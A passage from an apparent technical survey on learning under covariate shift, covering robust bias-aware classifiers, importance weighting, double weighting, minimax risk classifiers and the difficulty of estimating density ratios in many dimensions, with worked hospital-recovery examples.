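| Fixed price on distance (Sinha and colleagues) | Movement within the budget that the adversary used in training | Larger movements, for which the bound is looser; no certificate if the loss is not smooth | A distance, a price λ and a smooth model |
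| Adversarial risk | Movement of every input by up to ε | Any longer movement; new proportions of groups | A distance, a limit ε and a search strong enough to find the worst point |
| RBA classifier | Any labelling of the target inputs that agrees with the measured feature averages | Labellings that break those averages; errors in the density ratio | Unlabelled target inputs, a density ratio and a set of features |

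## What is proved when the adversary chooses the labels

Uncertainty balls are built around the source data and make no use of unlabelled data from the target. A hospital may have such data if it holds the records of its future patients but not their outcomes. The RBA classifier takes the target inputs as given and treats only their labels as uncertain.

### The game

Write p_s(x) and p_t(x) for the densities of the source and target inputs, so that w(x) = p_t(x)/p_s(x). In 2014 Liu and Ziebart defined the RBA classifier as the solution of

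minimise over P the maximum over Q in Ξ of E_t[ −log P(y|x) ], with y drawn from Q(y|x)

Here P(y|x) is the predictor's probability for label y at input x, Q(y|x) is the adversary's, and E_t averages over target inputs. The set Ξ contains every Q that satisfies

E_s[ f(x, y) ] = c, with y drawn from Q(y|x)

where f is a list of feature functions, c holds their averages in the labelled source data, and E_s averages over source inputs. The loss is an average over the target and the constraints are averages over the source. Most of what is unusual about the method comes from that mismatch.

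Suppose patients under 50 make up 80% of the source and 20% of the target. The only feature equals 1 when a patient recovers and 0 otherwise, and its source average is 0.9. The adversary may choose any recovery rates a for younger patients and b for older ones that satisfy 0.8a + 0.2b = 0.9. The choices range from a = 1 and b = 0.5 to a = 0.875 and b = 1.

### From the game to a formula

Log loss is convex in P and the expected loss is linear in Q, so a minimax theorem lets the players move in either order without changing the value of the game. Let the adversary go first. A predictor who knows Q can do no better than predict Q itself, because any other prediction adds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two to the expected loss. What remains is the entropy of Q, a measure of how unpredictable the labels are. The adversary's problem has become

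maximise over Q the entropy E_t[ −Σ_y Q(y|x) log Q(y|x) ], subject to E_s[ f(x, y) ] = c

In the example, the adversary maximises 0.2·H(a) + 0.8·H(b), where H is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome. Older patients have four fifths of the weight in this objective but only one fifth in the constraint. The adversary therefore makes their outcomes close to a coin toss and relies on recoveries among younger patients to meet the constraint.

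Lagrange multipliers give the exact answer. Attach multipliers θ to the feature constraints and ν(x) to the requirement that the probabilities at x add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to Q(y|x) to zero gives

−p_t(x)·[log Q(y|x) + 1] + p_s(x)·θ·f(x, y) + ν(x) = 0

Dividing by p_t(x) leaves log Q(y|x) equal to (1/w(x)) θ·f(x, y) plus terms that are the same for every label. The predictor copies the adversary, so

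P(y|x) = exp((1/w(x)) θ·f(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all labels. If w(x) = 1 everywhere, this is ordinary logistic regression. In the example 1/w is 4 for younger patients and 0.25 for older ones, and θ comes out at about 1.03. The classifier predicts recovery with probability 0.984 for a younger patient and 0.564 for an older one.

### Why training needs no target labels

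The best θ is the one that maximises the log-likelihood of the target labels, which nobody has. The gradient is available all the same. At a single point, the derivative of log P(y|x) with respect to θ is 1/w(x) times the difference between f(x, y) and its average under the model's own predictions. When we average over the target inputs, the density p_t(x) multiplies 1/w(x) = p_s(x)/p_t(x), and the target density cancels. This leaves

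gradient = c − E_s[ Σ_y P(y|x) f(x, y) ]

The term c comes from source labels, and the other term depends only on source inputs and the model's predictions. Training starts at θ = 0, compares the measured feature averages with the predicted ones, and adjusts θ until they agree. In the example, the model initially predicts 0.5 for everyone, so the gradient is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and θ rises until the predicted average, 0.8 × 0.984 + 0.2 × 0.564, equals 0.9. The problem is convex, so gradient steps reach the global optimum, though the algorithm never computes the loss it minimises.

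Because measured averages contain sampling error, Liu and Ziebart require the constraints to hold only approximately, which adds a penalty on the size of θ. One can choose how large to make the penalty using standard results on sampling error under the source distribution. In importance weighting, the right penalty depends instead on how well the source sample happens to represent the target.

### One prediction at several ratios

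Take a point with two possible labels, where θ·f is 2 higher for "recovers" than for "does not". The model's probability of recovery is 1/(1 + exp(−2/w(x))). With θ held fixed, the ratio alone produces these predictions:

| Source density ÷ target density, 1/w(x) | Probability of recovery | Log loss if the patient recovers | Log loss if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no source data here) | 0.500 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
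| 0.2 | 0.599 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 10.0 |

Where the source density falls to zero, the prediction is uniform. Liu and Ziebart argue that changing the labels of such points would barely affect the source averages, so the averages provide no evidence about those labels. Logistic regression, by contrast, grows more certain the farther a point lies from the decision boundary, whether or not there was any training data nearby.

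The prediction approaches certainty where the target density vanishes, and the data may not support this confidence either. In the two-group example, the classifier gives younger patients a 98.4% chance of recovery, although no measurement shows that they recover more often than the 90% average. The adversary makes their labels nearly certain because few target patients are young. The table's last column shows the loss from a mistake for an individual young patient.

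The ratio changes the confidence of a prediction but never which label is more likely. A user who wants only the label therefore doesn't need the ratio at a new input, as Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023) point out in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*. The ratio still affects accuracy indirectly, because the predictions that training compares with c depend on it.

### What the entropy guarantees

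Liu, Reyzin and Ziebart (2015), in *Shift-Pessimistic Active Learning Using Robust Bias-Aware Prediction*, proved that if the true labelling rule belongs to Ξ, the classifier's expected log loss on the target is at most the entropy of its own predictions there. By the derivation above, this entropy is the value of the game. The true rule is one of the adversary's possible moves, so it cannot cause a larger loss than the worst move.

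With exact constraints the two quantities are equal. The expected loss is E_t[log Z(x)] − θ·c for every labelling rule in Ξ, because the loss depends on the rule only through the averages that the constraints fix. In the example it is 0.564 whether the true recovery rates are 0.9 and 0.9, 1 and 0.5, or 0.875 and 1. A coin toss would give a loss of 0.693, so using one measured average yields a modest improvement under every permitted labelling.

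With approximate constraints, the entropy is an upper bound. Liu and colleagues show that this bound holds with probability at least 1 − α if the designer sets the slack wide enough to cover the sampling error with that probability.

The application was active learning, in which a program chooses which examples a person should label next. The labelled examples are the source and the whole pool is the target. Commonly, the program requests the label the model is least certain about. For logistic regression, that uncertainty may have little to do with the actual error on the pool, and the program can use up its allotted labels refining a boundary that does not exist. For the RBA classifier, lowering the uncertainty lowers a bound on the loss. The setting is also favourable because the pool is a known list of points, so only the density of the labelled examples needs estimating.

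### Too few constraints and too many

The features restrict the adversary in the RBA classifier, whereas in logistic regression they determine how the model extrapolates. The adversary in the example had to match only one average, and it could do so almost entirely with young patients. Suppose now that the hospital will see no patient under 50. The labels of young patients then don't affect the classifier's loss, so the adversary can set a = 1, which leaves 0.8 + 0.2b = 0.9 and b = 0.5. The classifier therefore predicts a 50% chance of recovery for the hospital's patients, as it would have with no source data, even though 90% of source patients recovered.

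A second feature, which counts recoveries among older patients separately, removes this freedom. If both groups recovered at a rate of 0.9, the classifier must predict 0.9 for each, and the guaranteed loss on the original target falls from 0.564 to 0.325. But the estimate of the new average is less precise because only 20 of the 100 source patients are older. Its standard error is 0.067, compared with 0.030 for the average over all patients.

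*Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* illustrates the gain on simulated two-dimensional data. Replacing simple averages with features up to third order reduced the entropy on the target from 0.93 to 0.73 bits and the log loss from 0.74 to 0.53 bits, where a uniform guess scores 1 bit. The true boundary was a straight line, so the extra features helped by constraining the adversary rather than by letting the classifier fit a curved boundary.

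How much more data the extra constraints require depends on what one wants to bound. For every constraint to hold at once, each needs a somewhat wider margin. For features between 0 and 1 and 1,000 examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.052 for six constraints and 0.082 for 20,000, at 95% confidence. The increase is small, but 20,000 small margins together can leave the adversary a lot of freedom in choosing the labels.

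A theorem in the 2017 paper by Liu and Ziebart counts the total. With m examples and n features, the trained classifier's worst-case target loss exceeds the best achievable by at most

n · log(2n/δ) / (4Mm)

with probability 1 − δ, where M measures how sharply the training objective curves. Going from the six constraints of their two-coordinate example to the 5,151 that the same recipe gives for 100 coordinates multiplies this bound by about 1,900, if M stays the same and δ is 0.05. The theorem assumes that all density estimates are accurate. It also compares the classifier with the best θ for the chosen features, and the best θ may still predict something close to uniform.

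### Kernels

A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two examples and replaces a long, even infinite, list of features. For ERM, the best model is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, so nobody has to write the features out. This result, the representer theorem, does not apply directly to the RBA classifier because the classifier's objective is an expectation over target labels. *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction* extends the theorem to the RBA classifier. The score at a target point is 1/w(x) times a weighted average, over the source distribution, of similarities to source examples. The gradient again needs only source data.

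The paper then proves that the classifier is consistent, meaning that as data accumulate, its target loss converges to the best possible and its error rate converges to that of the ideal classifier. The proof requires a universal kernel, which can approximate any continuous function, and a penalty that shrinks slowly enough. Both densities must also be positive everywhere, and the ratio must be accurate. Under these conditions, the kernel eventually determines the labels wherever the source has positive probability, so the adversary can no longer choose them.

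The method's pessimism therefore comes from having finite data and a finite list of features. The theorem gives no rate at which the pessimism fades as both grow, and a kernel reduces the computation but not the number of examples needed. A region that holds one source point in a million will keep its near-uniform predictions until the sample is very large.

### Importance weighting as a special case

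Suppose the constraints refer to the target instead of the source:

E_t[ f(x, y) ] = c′, where c′ is the source average of w(x)·f(x, y)

In the derivation, p_t(x) now multiplies both the entropy and the constraint, so the ratio cancels and P(y|x) is proportional to exp(θ·f(x, y)), the form of logistic regression. The best θ minimises E_t[log Z(x)] − θ·c′. Also estimating the first term from weighted source examples makes the objective the average of w(x) times the log loss, which importance weighting minimises. Liu and Ziebart proved this equivalence in 2014 and called its assumption, that reweighted source statistics represent the target, very strong.

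With overlap and unlimited data, the assumption holds because the weighted average converges to the target average. It is a strong assumption when the sample is small. In the two-group example, 20 older patients out of 100 carry 80% of the weight, and the standard error of the recovery rate rises from 0.030 to 0.054.

Even with perfect estimates, the two methods make different bets. Given only the overall recovery rate as a feature, importance weighting predicts the target's average rate for every patient:

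| True recovery rates (younger, older) | Loss of importance weighting | Loss of RBA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.875, 1 | 0.117 | 0.564 |
| 0.9, 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.564 |
| 1, 0.5 | 0.673 | 0.564 |

Importance weighting wins by a wide margin in the first two rows. RBA has the better worst case, and pays for it everywhere else.

Liu and Ziebart's 2017 paper interpolates between RBA and importance weighting using a generalisation distribution, the input distribution to which the designer believes the source averages carry over. Its density replaces p_s(x) in the classifier's exponent. Choosing the source distribution gives RBA, and choosing the target gives importance weighting. In a simulation with 5% of the labels flipped, widening this distribution beyond the source at first reduced the target loss, but going all the way to the target made it worse. Liu and Ziebart could see where to stop because they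 had the target labels, but a practitioner without those labels has to rely on judgement.

### Separate views of the features

The 2017 paper also lets features in different "views" have different ratios. A view is a subset of the input variables, such as the English text of a document that also exists in French. If only some variables have shifted, a single ratio for the whole input lowers confidence in every variable, including those that have not shifted.

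Suppose there are ten independent inputs and, at some point, the source density of each is 0.8 times its target density. The joint ratio 1/w(x) is then 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. If each input contributes 0.2 to a total score gap of 2, the ordinary RBA classifier shrinks the gap to 0.21 and gives the likelier label a probability of 0.55. Treating each input as its own view shrinks the gap only to 1.6 and gives that label a probability of 0.83.

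The gain comes from an added assumption, and it increases variance. For each view, we assume that the source averages remain informative once we reweight the other variables to match the target. In this example, the reweighting multiplies the point's contribution by (1/0.8)⁹, or about 7.5, which reintroduces the large training weights that RBA had avoided. Views help most when nearly all the shift is in a few variables and the designer knows which ones.

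### Other losses, and regression

Many users care only about the number of mistakes, which 0–1 loss measures. For this loss, the same paper reduces the problem at each input to a small game, solvable by linear programming, in which a predictor and an adversary each choose probabilities for the labels. The resulting predictions stay confident where source and target overlap and become uniform more abruptly outside the overlap than under log loss, where confidence fades gradually.

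In regression, the designer must also supply a base distribution as a default. No distribution is uniform over all real numbers, so "as uncertain as possible" has no meaning without a base. *Robust Covariate Shift Regression* (2016) introduced the method, and *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits* (2024) explains why users of the method choose a Gaussian base and quadratic features, which make the prediction Gaussian as well.

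The base and the source data are combined like two measurements, each weighted by its precision (one over the variance). Suppose the base has mean 0 and variance 1, and the source data have mean 10 and precision 9, scaled by 1/w(x). At 1/w = 1 the prediction has mean 9 and variance 0.1. At 1/w = 1/9 it has mean 5 and variance 0.5, and with no source data it returns to the base. The predicted value changes with the ratio, unlike the likelier label in classification, so an error in the ratio or a poorly chosen base makes the predicted value wrong as well as the confidence.

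*Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control* (2019) used such predictions for the unknown aerodynamic forces on a landing aircraft, where a controller needs an estimate of how reliable its model is in conditions it has not tried. The policy-evaluation paper uses records of an old decision rule to estimate how a new one would have performed. If the cases have not changed, its ratio is the old rule's probability of an action divided by the new rule's, and an operator who wrote both rules knows it exactly.

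### Minimax risk classifiers

Minimax risk classifiers are a parallel line of work with a freer adversary. *Minimax risk classifiers with 0-1 loss* (2022) supplied the theory for counting mistakes. The adversary picks a joint distribution of inputs and labels, subject to

|E[Φ(x, y)] − τ| ≤ λ

for each feature in Φ, where τ holds the measured averages and λ the margins of error. *Efficient Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers in High Dimensions* (2023) sets each margin to the feature's standard deviation divided by √n. A feature with a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a margin of 0.05 from 100 examples and 0.005 from 10,000.

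Training returns a classifier and the value of the game. *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* (2025) states that this value is an upper bound on the expected error whenever the true distribution lies in the set. The optimal rule assigns labels at random with certain probabilities. Always choosing the most probable label instead leads to at most twice as many mistakes on average as the random rule. Whenever the most probable label is wrong, the random rule gives the true label a probability of at most one half, so it would also err at least half the time.

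In this basic form, the margins protect against sampling error, provided the source and target distributions are the same. Adapting the method to covariate shift requires weights.

### Weighting both sides

Importance weighting puts weights on the training examples, and they can become enormous where the source is thin. RBA puts them on the features of the target inputs, where they can become enormous if the target is thin. Segovia-Martín and colleagues use both kinds at once. A training weight β(x) and a target weight α(x) give

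E_t[ α(x) f(x, y) ] = E_s[ β(x) f(x, y) ]

for every function f, provided that α(x)·p_t(x) = β(x)·p_s(x). Many pairs satisfy this. Theirs is

α(x) = min(C/w(x), 1) and β(x) = min(w(x), C)

which keeps β below a chosen cap C and α below 1. Neither distribution has to cover the other, because α is zero where there are no source data and β is zero where there will be no target data. The classifier is a minimax risk classifier whose adversary must match the weighted averages, with the target inputs fixed. For log loss, α multiplies the score in the exponent, as 1/w(x) does in RBA.

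If B is the largest value of w(x), setting C = B/√D divides the largest training weight by √D. Sampling error in the weighted averages depends on that weight and on the square root of the number of examples, so the bound improves as if the sample were D times larger. The table below compares the methods for the three age groups introduced earlier, whose density ratios are 0.2, 1 and 5. Each cell gives β, then α.

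| Age group | Importance weighting | RBA | Double weighting, D = 4 | Double weighting, D = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.2, 1 | 1, 5 | 0.2, 1 | 0.2, 1 |
| 40 to 64 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 65 and over | 5, 1 | 1, 0.2 | 2.5, 0.5 | 1, 0.2 |

At D = 4 the oldest patients' training weight falls from 5 to 2.5, but α halves their scores, so a score gap of 2 gives a probability of 0.73 instead of 0.88. The youngest patients avoid the fivefold multiplier that RBA would apply.

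The factor D compares two upper bounds, and the actual gain may be smaller. In this example, at D = 4, the average squared training weight, which governs the typical error, falls by a factor of 2.8, from 2.92 to 1.05. The bound also consists of more than sampling error, since it includes the loss the classifier would have with perfectly measured averages. That loss depends on α too, and smaller values of α constrain the adversary less.

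When C is below the smallest ratio, 0.2 here, β equals C everywhere and α equals C/w(x). C then cancels from both sides of the constraint, and the result is the RBA classifier. Reducing C from 0.2 to 0.1 therefore raises D from 625 to 2,500 without changing any predictions. The theorem still holds, because its error term also contains the distance between the learned parameters and the ideal ones, and that distance doubles. But D can't be read as a multiplier on the size of a dataset.

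When the densities are unknown, Segovia-Martín and colleagues choose both sets of weights to make the weighted source and target inputs as similar as possible under a kernel-based measure. With D = 1 this is kernel mean matching, an established way to find importance weights. They then choose the D that gives the lowest minimax risk, since ordinary cross-validation measures performance on the wrong distribution. They set the margins λ as small as possible while some labelling of the target inputs still meets the constraints. The true labelling may not meet them, so the minimax risk in their practical algorithm is an estimate of the error and is not guaranteed to bound it.

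### Two recent alternatives

Work from 2025 and 2026 on covariate shift also aims to reduce dependence on the ratio, though without an adversary who chooses labels. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) studies a method that combines a pilot model of the labels with importance weighting. A correction term built from the pilot cancels the leading part of the error caused by a wrong ratio. *TILT* (2026) adds a penalty computed on unlabelled target inputs to the training loss. In simulated regressions it matched ERM and exact importance weighting when there was no shift, and was the most stable of the methods as the shift grew. Those runs used 128 labelled target examples to choose settings, whereas the theory in this section uses none.

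### What the guarantee depends on

The bound on the RBA classifier's target loss depends on accurate feature averages, a correct density ratio and covariate shift. Without target labels, one can check some of these conditions much more thoroughly than others.

The feature averages concern only the source, so a practitioner can check whether they agree within the margins on held-out labelled source examples, and can widen the margins if they do not.

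The ratio can be partly tested, because weighting the source inputs by a correct w(x) must reproduce the target average of any function of the inputs. If an estimate gave older patients in the two-group example a weight of 2 instead of 4, their share of the reweighted source would be 40%, while their share of the unlabelled records would be 80%. Passing this check for some functions does not prove that the ratio is correct everywhere, and with many inputs there are too many possible functions to try.

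Liu and colleagues describe what happens when the density ratio is wrong. If the estimated source density is too concentrated around the labelled points, predictions become needlessly uniform. If it is too spread out, predictions become confident where no data support them, and the guarantee probably fails. If the target density is wrong, the guarantee applies to some other population. *Robust Classification under Covariate Shift with Application to Active Learning* (Liu, 2016) left the requirements on the ratio to future study, and the kernel paper a year later did the same for inaccurate ratios in higher dimensions.

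No such check exists for covariate shift itself, as Amodei and colleagues objected. *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* adds a term to its bound to account for a change in the labelling rule. The term is zero if covariate shift holds, but we cannot tell from the unlabelled target sample how large it should be.

Suppose the recovery rate of older patients drops from 0.9 in the source to 0.5 in the target, perhaps because a drug has stopped working. The unlabelled records look the same as before. The RBA classifier with one constraint had a guaranteed loss of 0.564, but its actual loss is 0.647, still slightly better than a coin toss. The version with a separate constraint for older patients had a guaranteed loss of 0.325, but its actual loss is 1.03. The extra constraint was an accurate measurement of the source, but it increased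 the loss by ruling out the labelling that occurred in the target.

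## What theory says about density ratios in many dimensions

The guarantees for importance weighting and for the RBA classifier both assume a correct density ratio. When the inputs have many coordinates, the ratio is hard to estimate from samples, and even the exact ratio can be almost useless. Most papers on density ratios propose better estimators, which help only with the first problem.

### A small shift in every coordinate

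Suppose the source inputs have d independent coordinates, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The target differs only in that every mean is 0.2. On a graph of any one coordinate, the two bell curves would nearly coincide. Nobody has to estimate the ratio here, because it has a formula:

w(x) = exp(0.2·(x₁ + … + x_d) − 0.02d)

The effective sample size is roughly n/E_s[w²], the number of examples divided by the average squared weight. The coordinates are independent, so each one multiplies that average by exp(0.04), about 1.04, and d coordinates give exp(0.04d).

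| Coordinates d | E_s[w²] | What 10,000 examples are worth | Best accuracy at telling source from target | 1/w(x) at a typical target point | RBA probability there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.49 | 6,700 | 62% | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 55 | 180 | 84% | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | essentially none | 99.9% | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.50 |

The last column assumes two labels whose scores differ by 2. Where w(x) = 1, the RBA classifier gives the higher-scoring label a probability of 0.88.

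At d = 1,000, a typical source example has a weight of about two billionths, while the largest weight among 10,000 examples is probably around 60. The weights should average 1, but in a typical sample they average about 0.01, so the weighted loss is far too small. Dividing by the sum of the weights corrects the scale, but the estimate then depends on a handful of examples.

The RBA classifier avoids this problem because it never multiplies a training loss by w(x), but its exponent contains 1/w(x), which causes the opposite problem. At a typical target point 1/w(x) is near exp(−20), so the predictions are practically uniform. Only about one target point in 1,300 lies where the source density is at least as high as the target density. Training cannot compensate with a larger θ, because the source averages it has to match come mostly from points where 1/w(x) is near exp(+20), and a θ of a few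 billionths already gives confident predictions there. The guarantee on the target loss still holds, but the guaranteed loss is close to that of a coin toss.

Double weighting, which splits the correction between training and target data, doesn't solve the problem in this example either. With a cap of C = exp(10), training weights can still reach 22,000, and a typical target point's score is multiplied by 0.00005.

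For normal distributions with the same covariance, E_s[w²] depends only on the distance between the two means, measured against the spread of the data in that direction, so extra coordinates raise it only if they increase that distance. If only ten of the 1,000 coordinates had shifted, 10,000 examples would still be worth 6,700. If all 1,000 had shifted but every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the same examples would be worth about 9,200, because correlated coordinates often rise by 0.2 together even without a shift. The independent case is so bad because each coordinate gives weak evidence about which distribution a point came from, and 1,000 of them together make it nearly certain.

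### How many examples known weights require

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, take the weights as known and bound the gap between the weighted training loss and the target loss. For one fixed model with losses between 0 and 1, m examples and a largest possible weight of M, the target loss exceeds the weighted average by at most

2M·log(1/δ)/(3m) + √(2·E_s[w²]·log(1/δ)/m)

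with probability 1 − δ. The hospital's three age groups had weights of 0.2, 1 and 5, so M = 5 and E_s[w²] = 2.92. With 1,000 patients and δ = 0.05, the two terms are 0.01 and 0.13. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the largest weight, gives 0.19. For moderately large samples, then, the second moment matters more than the maximum.

It also limits what is possible. When the weights are bounded, the sample is large enough and the class includes a model that is always wrong, Cortes and colleagues prove that the gap for some model reaches √((E_s[w²] − 1)/(4m)) with a probability that does not shrink as data accumulate. (The probability they can guarantee is only about 0.001, so this is a statement about rates more than about any one dataset.)

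Often the weights have no maximum. In the Gaussian example they are unbounded at every d, because a point far enough out in the direction of the shift can have an arbitrarily large weight. A finite second moment still gives a guarantee, but the error shrinks as m^(−3/8) instead of m^(−1/2). If source and target are normal with the same centre, even the second moment is infinite when the source's standard deviation is about 0.71 of the target's or less. Weighting can fail badly even in two dimensions, and more dimensions make failure easier to produce. In a two-dimensional experiment by Cortes and colleagues, using mixtures of normal distributions, the weighted classifier still had an error rate near 50% after 5,000 examples when the source's standard deviation was 0.3 of the target's, but it learned fairly quickly when the ratio was 0.75.

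The second moment can also overstate the sample size needed, because weights too rare to appear in practice can dominate it. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, replace it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence L, the average of log w(x) over target points. They prove that about exp(L) examples are necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate when log w(x) stays close to its average. Intuitively, a typical target point then has a weight of about exp(L), so points like it are about exp(L) times rarer in the source, and a source sample much smaller than exp(L) will probably contain none of them.

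In the Gaussian example L is 0.02d, half the exponent of the second moment. At d = 1,000 this lowers the requirement from 2 × 10¹⁷ examples to about 5 × 10⁸. The threshold is sharp only on a logarithmic scale. The standard deviation of log w(x) is 6.3 here, so the transition from failure to success runs from roughly a million examples to a few hundred billion. The difference between the two requirements matters little with 10,000 labelled examples, which is far below even the low end of that range.

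*Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that exp(L) never exceeds the second moment and can be arbitrarily far below it. The second moment can even be infinite while L is finite. The necessity half of the theorem concerns the worst function to average, which is the constant 1, so estimating a particular loss may take fewer examples. Chatterjee and Diaconis also warn against judging convergence by the variance computed from the sample, which can be small because the sample has missed all the large weights.

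### Overlap becomes a stronger assumption

Much theory avoids these difficulties by assuming that the density ratio is bounded. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) examines what that assumption implies when there are many variables. The paper is about comparing treated and untreated people, but the same mathematics applies to source and target distributions.

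By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of any function can differ between source and target by at most its source standard deviation times √(E_s[w²] − 1). Applying this to the direction in which the means differ gives

distance between the means ≤ √(largest source variance in any direction × (E_s[w²] − 1))

If the source coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1 and the mean of each shifts by 0.2, then E_s[w²] must be at least 1 + 0.04d, whatever the shapes of the two distributions. At d = 1,000 that bound is 41, so 10,000 source examples have an effective sample size of at most 244. For Gaussians, E_s[w²] is far larger than this bound.

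Suppose the ratio lies between 1/9 and 9 everywhere. If the coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1, the difference in means, averaged over the d coordinates, is at most 2.67/√d. A shift of 0.2 in every coordinate is therefore possible only if d is at most 177. The bound also implies that no classifier can tell source points from target points more than 90% of the time when the two are equally common. A practitioner can use this to check the assumption, because if a classifier reaches 99% on held-out points, the ratio cannot lie within those limits.

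One response is to trim the data to the region where both distributions have reasonable density. D'Amour and colleagues use the best classifier's error rate to bound how much data remains. In the Gaussian example at d = 1,000, keeping only points that a perfectly calibrated classifier gives at least a 10% probability of belonging to each distribution would discard over 99% of the data. The remaining points also represent a different population from the one the user cared about.

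Recording more variables makes covariate shift more plausible, because fewer hidden causes can change the labels while the recorded inputs stay the same. But each extra variable may also help distinguish source from target. Causal inference has the same tension between measuring every confounder and keeping the treated and control groups comparable.

D'Amour and colleagues describe two structures that ease this problem. The density ratio may depend on only a few of the variables, or a hidden factor with good overlap may account for the whole difference between the groups. In either case, overlap in those few variables or that factor guarantees overlap in all the variables. Strong correlation among the variables also loosens the bound on the means, as in the Gaussian example, because the largest variance in any direction then grows with d.

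Overlap can also fail completely. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes targets that the source does not cover as typical of modern high-dimensional problems. For example, if the source photographs come from a camera circling a statue at one height and the target photographs from a camera circling at another, each set forms a closed curve in pixel space. The curves need not meet, and if they don't, there is no density ratio to estimate. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a distinct level of failure from thin overlap. This survey is about sequences, such as a chain of actions or the logged responses of a language model, where the second moment multiplies over time steps as it does over coordinates above. A second moment of 1.04 per step over 1,000 independent steps gives the same result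 as the bottom row of the first table.

### Hardness for every method

Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, proved that under covariate shift the total number of examples required by any method, even one that uses no density ratio, grows without bound as the set of possible inputs grows. This holds even under strong assumptions about how source and target are related, and even when a small, known class of models contains a perfect one for the target.

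Suppose each record consists of answers to forty yes-or-no questions. There are about a trillion possible sets of answers, so if the answers are spread evenly, a thousand source records and a thousand target records will almost certainly have none in common. Unless we assume that similar records have similar labels or similar density ratios, we cannot tell from the samples which source records matter for the target.

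Ben-David and Urner also show that in some settings most of the required examples can be unlabelled target data, and the learner needs only as many labelled examples as in ordinary learning. This helps because unlabelled records are often cheap to collect, but the number of them required still grows with the size of the input space.

*On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* measures the difficulty of a particular problem rather than the worst-case problem. It averages over the labelling rules that remain plausible given the data, takes the entropy of the resulting target labels, and proves that this entropy gives a lower bound on any learner's risk. The RBA classifier's entropy plays a related role, but uses a worst case instead of the average over plausible rules.

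### Estimating the ratio

The oldest approach estimates the two densities separately and divides one by the other. With kernel density estimators, the user must choose how wide a bump to place at each data point. Narrow bumps leave gaps between the points, while wide ones blur the shape of the density. In many dimensions no width works well. If 10,000 points are spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube, a box half as wide as the cube in every direction is already too large to count as local, yet it contains only about ten points.

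With the best width, the typical error for a density with two continuous derivatives shrinks as n^(−2/(4+d)). Halving the error takes 8 times as much data when d = 2, 128 times when d = 10, and about 5 × 10¹⁵ times when d = 100. Dividing by the estimated source density then magnifies the errors wherever that density is small, which is where the weights are large.

Estimating the ratio directly can be much easier. If source and target are identical, the ratio is 1 everywhere, however complicated the distributions are. Awaya, Xu and Ma (2025) argue in *Two-sample Comparison through Additive Tree Models for Density Ratios* that a milder version of this is typical, since the two samples people compare tend to resemble each other far more than either resembles a uniform distribution.

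Least-squares fitting shows how to avoid the densities altogether. We would like to choose a function r(x) that minimises E_s[(r(x) − w(x))²]. Expanding the square gives

E_s[r(x)²] − 2·E_t[r(x)] + a constant

because averaging r(x)·w(x) over the source is the same as averaging r(x) over the target. Both averages come straight from samples. A related method, KLIEP (Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure), maximises the average of log r(x) over target points while requiring r(x) to average 1 over source points.

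Kernel mean matching assigns weights only to the source points, making the weighted source averages of a kernel's features as close as possible to the target averages, usually with a cap on each weight. In many dimensions, the kernel's width becomes a problem. In the Gaussian example at d = 1,000, typical squared distances are about 2,000 within the source and 2,040 between source and target. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, every pair of different points has a similarity of practically zero. With a width of √d, the corresponding similarities are about 0.368 and 0.361. A kernel that wide mainly compares simple averages such as means, and matching those does not determine the density ratio at each point.

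*Robust and Sparse Estimation of Unbounded Density Ratio under Heavy Contamination* (Nagumo and Fujisawa, 2025) places KLIEP, least squares, kernel mean matching and the classifier method described below in one family. Each method uses a convex function to measure the gap between r(x) and w(x). Least squares and kernel mean matching use the same function, while KLIEP and the classifier method each use their own.

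Estimating the ratio directly still gets harder as the dimension d grows. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Projection Pursuit Density Ratio Estimation*, explain why for estimators that add up p fixed basis functions. The error from having too few functions is of order p^(−s/d), where s measures how smooth the ratio is, and the error from sampling is of order √(p/n), where n is the sample size. Balancing the two gives an error of order n^(−s/(2s+d)), which for s = 2 is the same rate as for estimating densities. Direct methods do better when the ratio is smoother than the densities, because s is then larger. In their simulations, KLIEP and a least-squares method recovered the shape of the ratio with two variables but did badly with ten.

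### What happens when a classifier separates the samples

The most convenient estimator for images or text trains a classifier to tell target inputs from source inputs. If D(x) is its probability that x came from the target, then

w(x) = (number of source points / number of target points) × D(x)/(1 − D(x))

With 10,000 source points, 1,000 target points and D(x) = 0.2, the ratio is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. The factor of 10 corrects for the unequal sample sizes, but Awaya and colleagues point out that it causes problems when training is stopped early. Boosting, which builds a classifier out of many small trees, usually starts from D(x) = 0.5, which the correction turns into a ratio of 10 everywhere instead of the natural starting point of 1. Their own loss function averages the two samples separately, so boosting starts from a ratio of 1.

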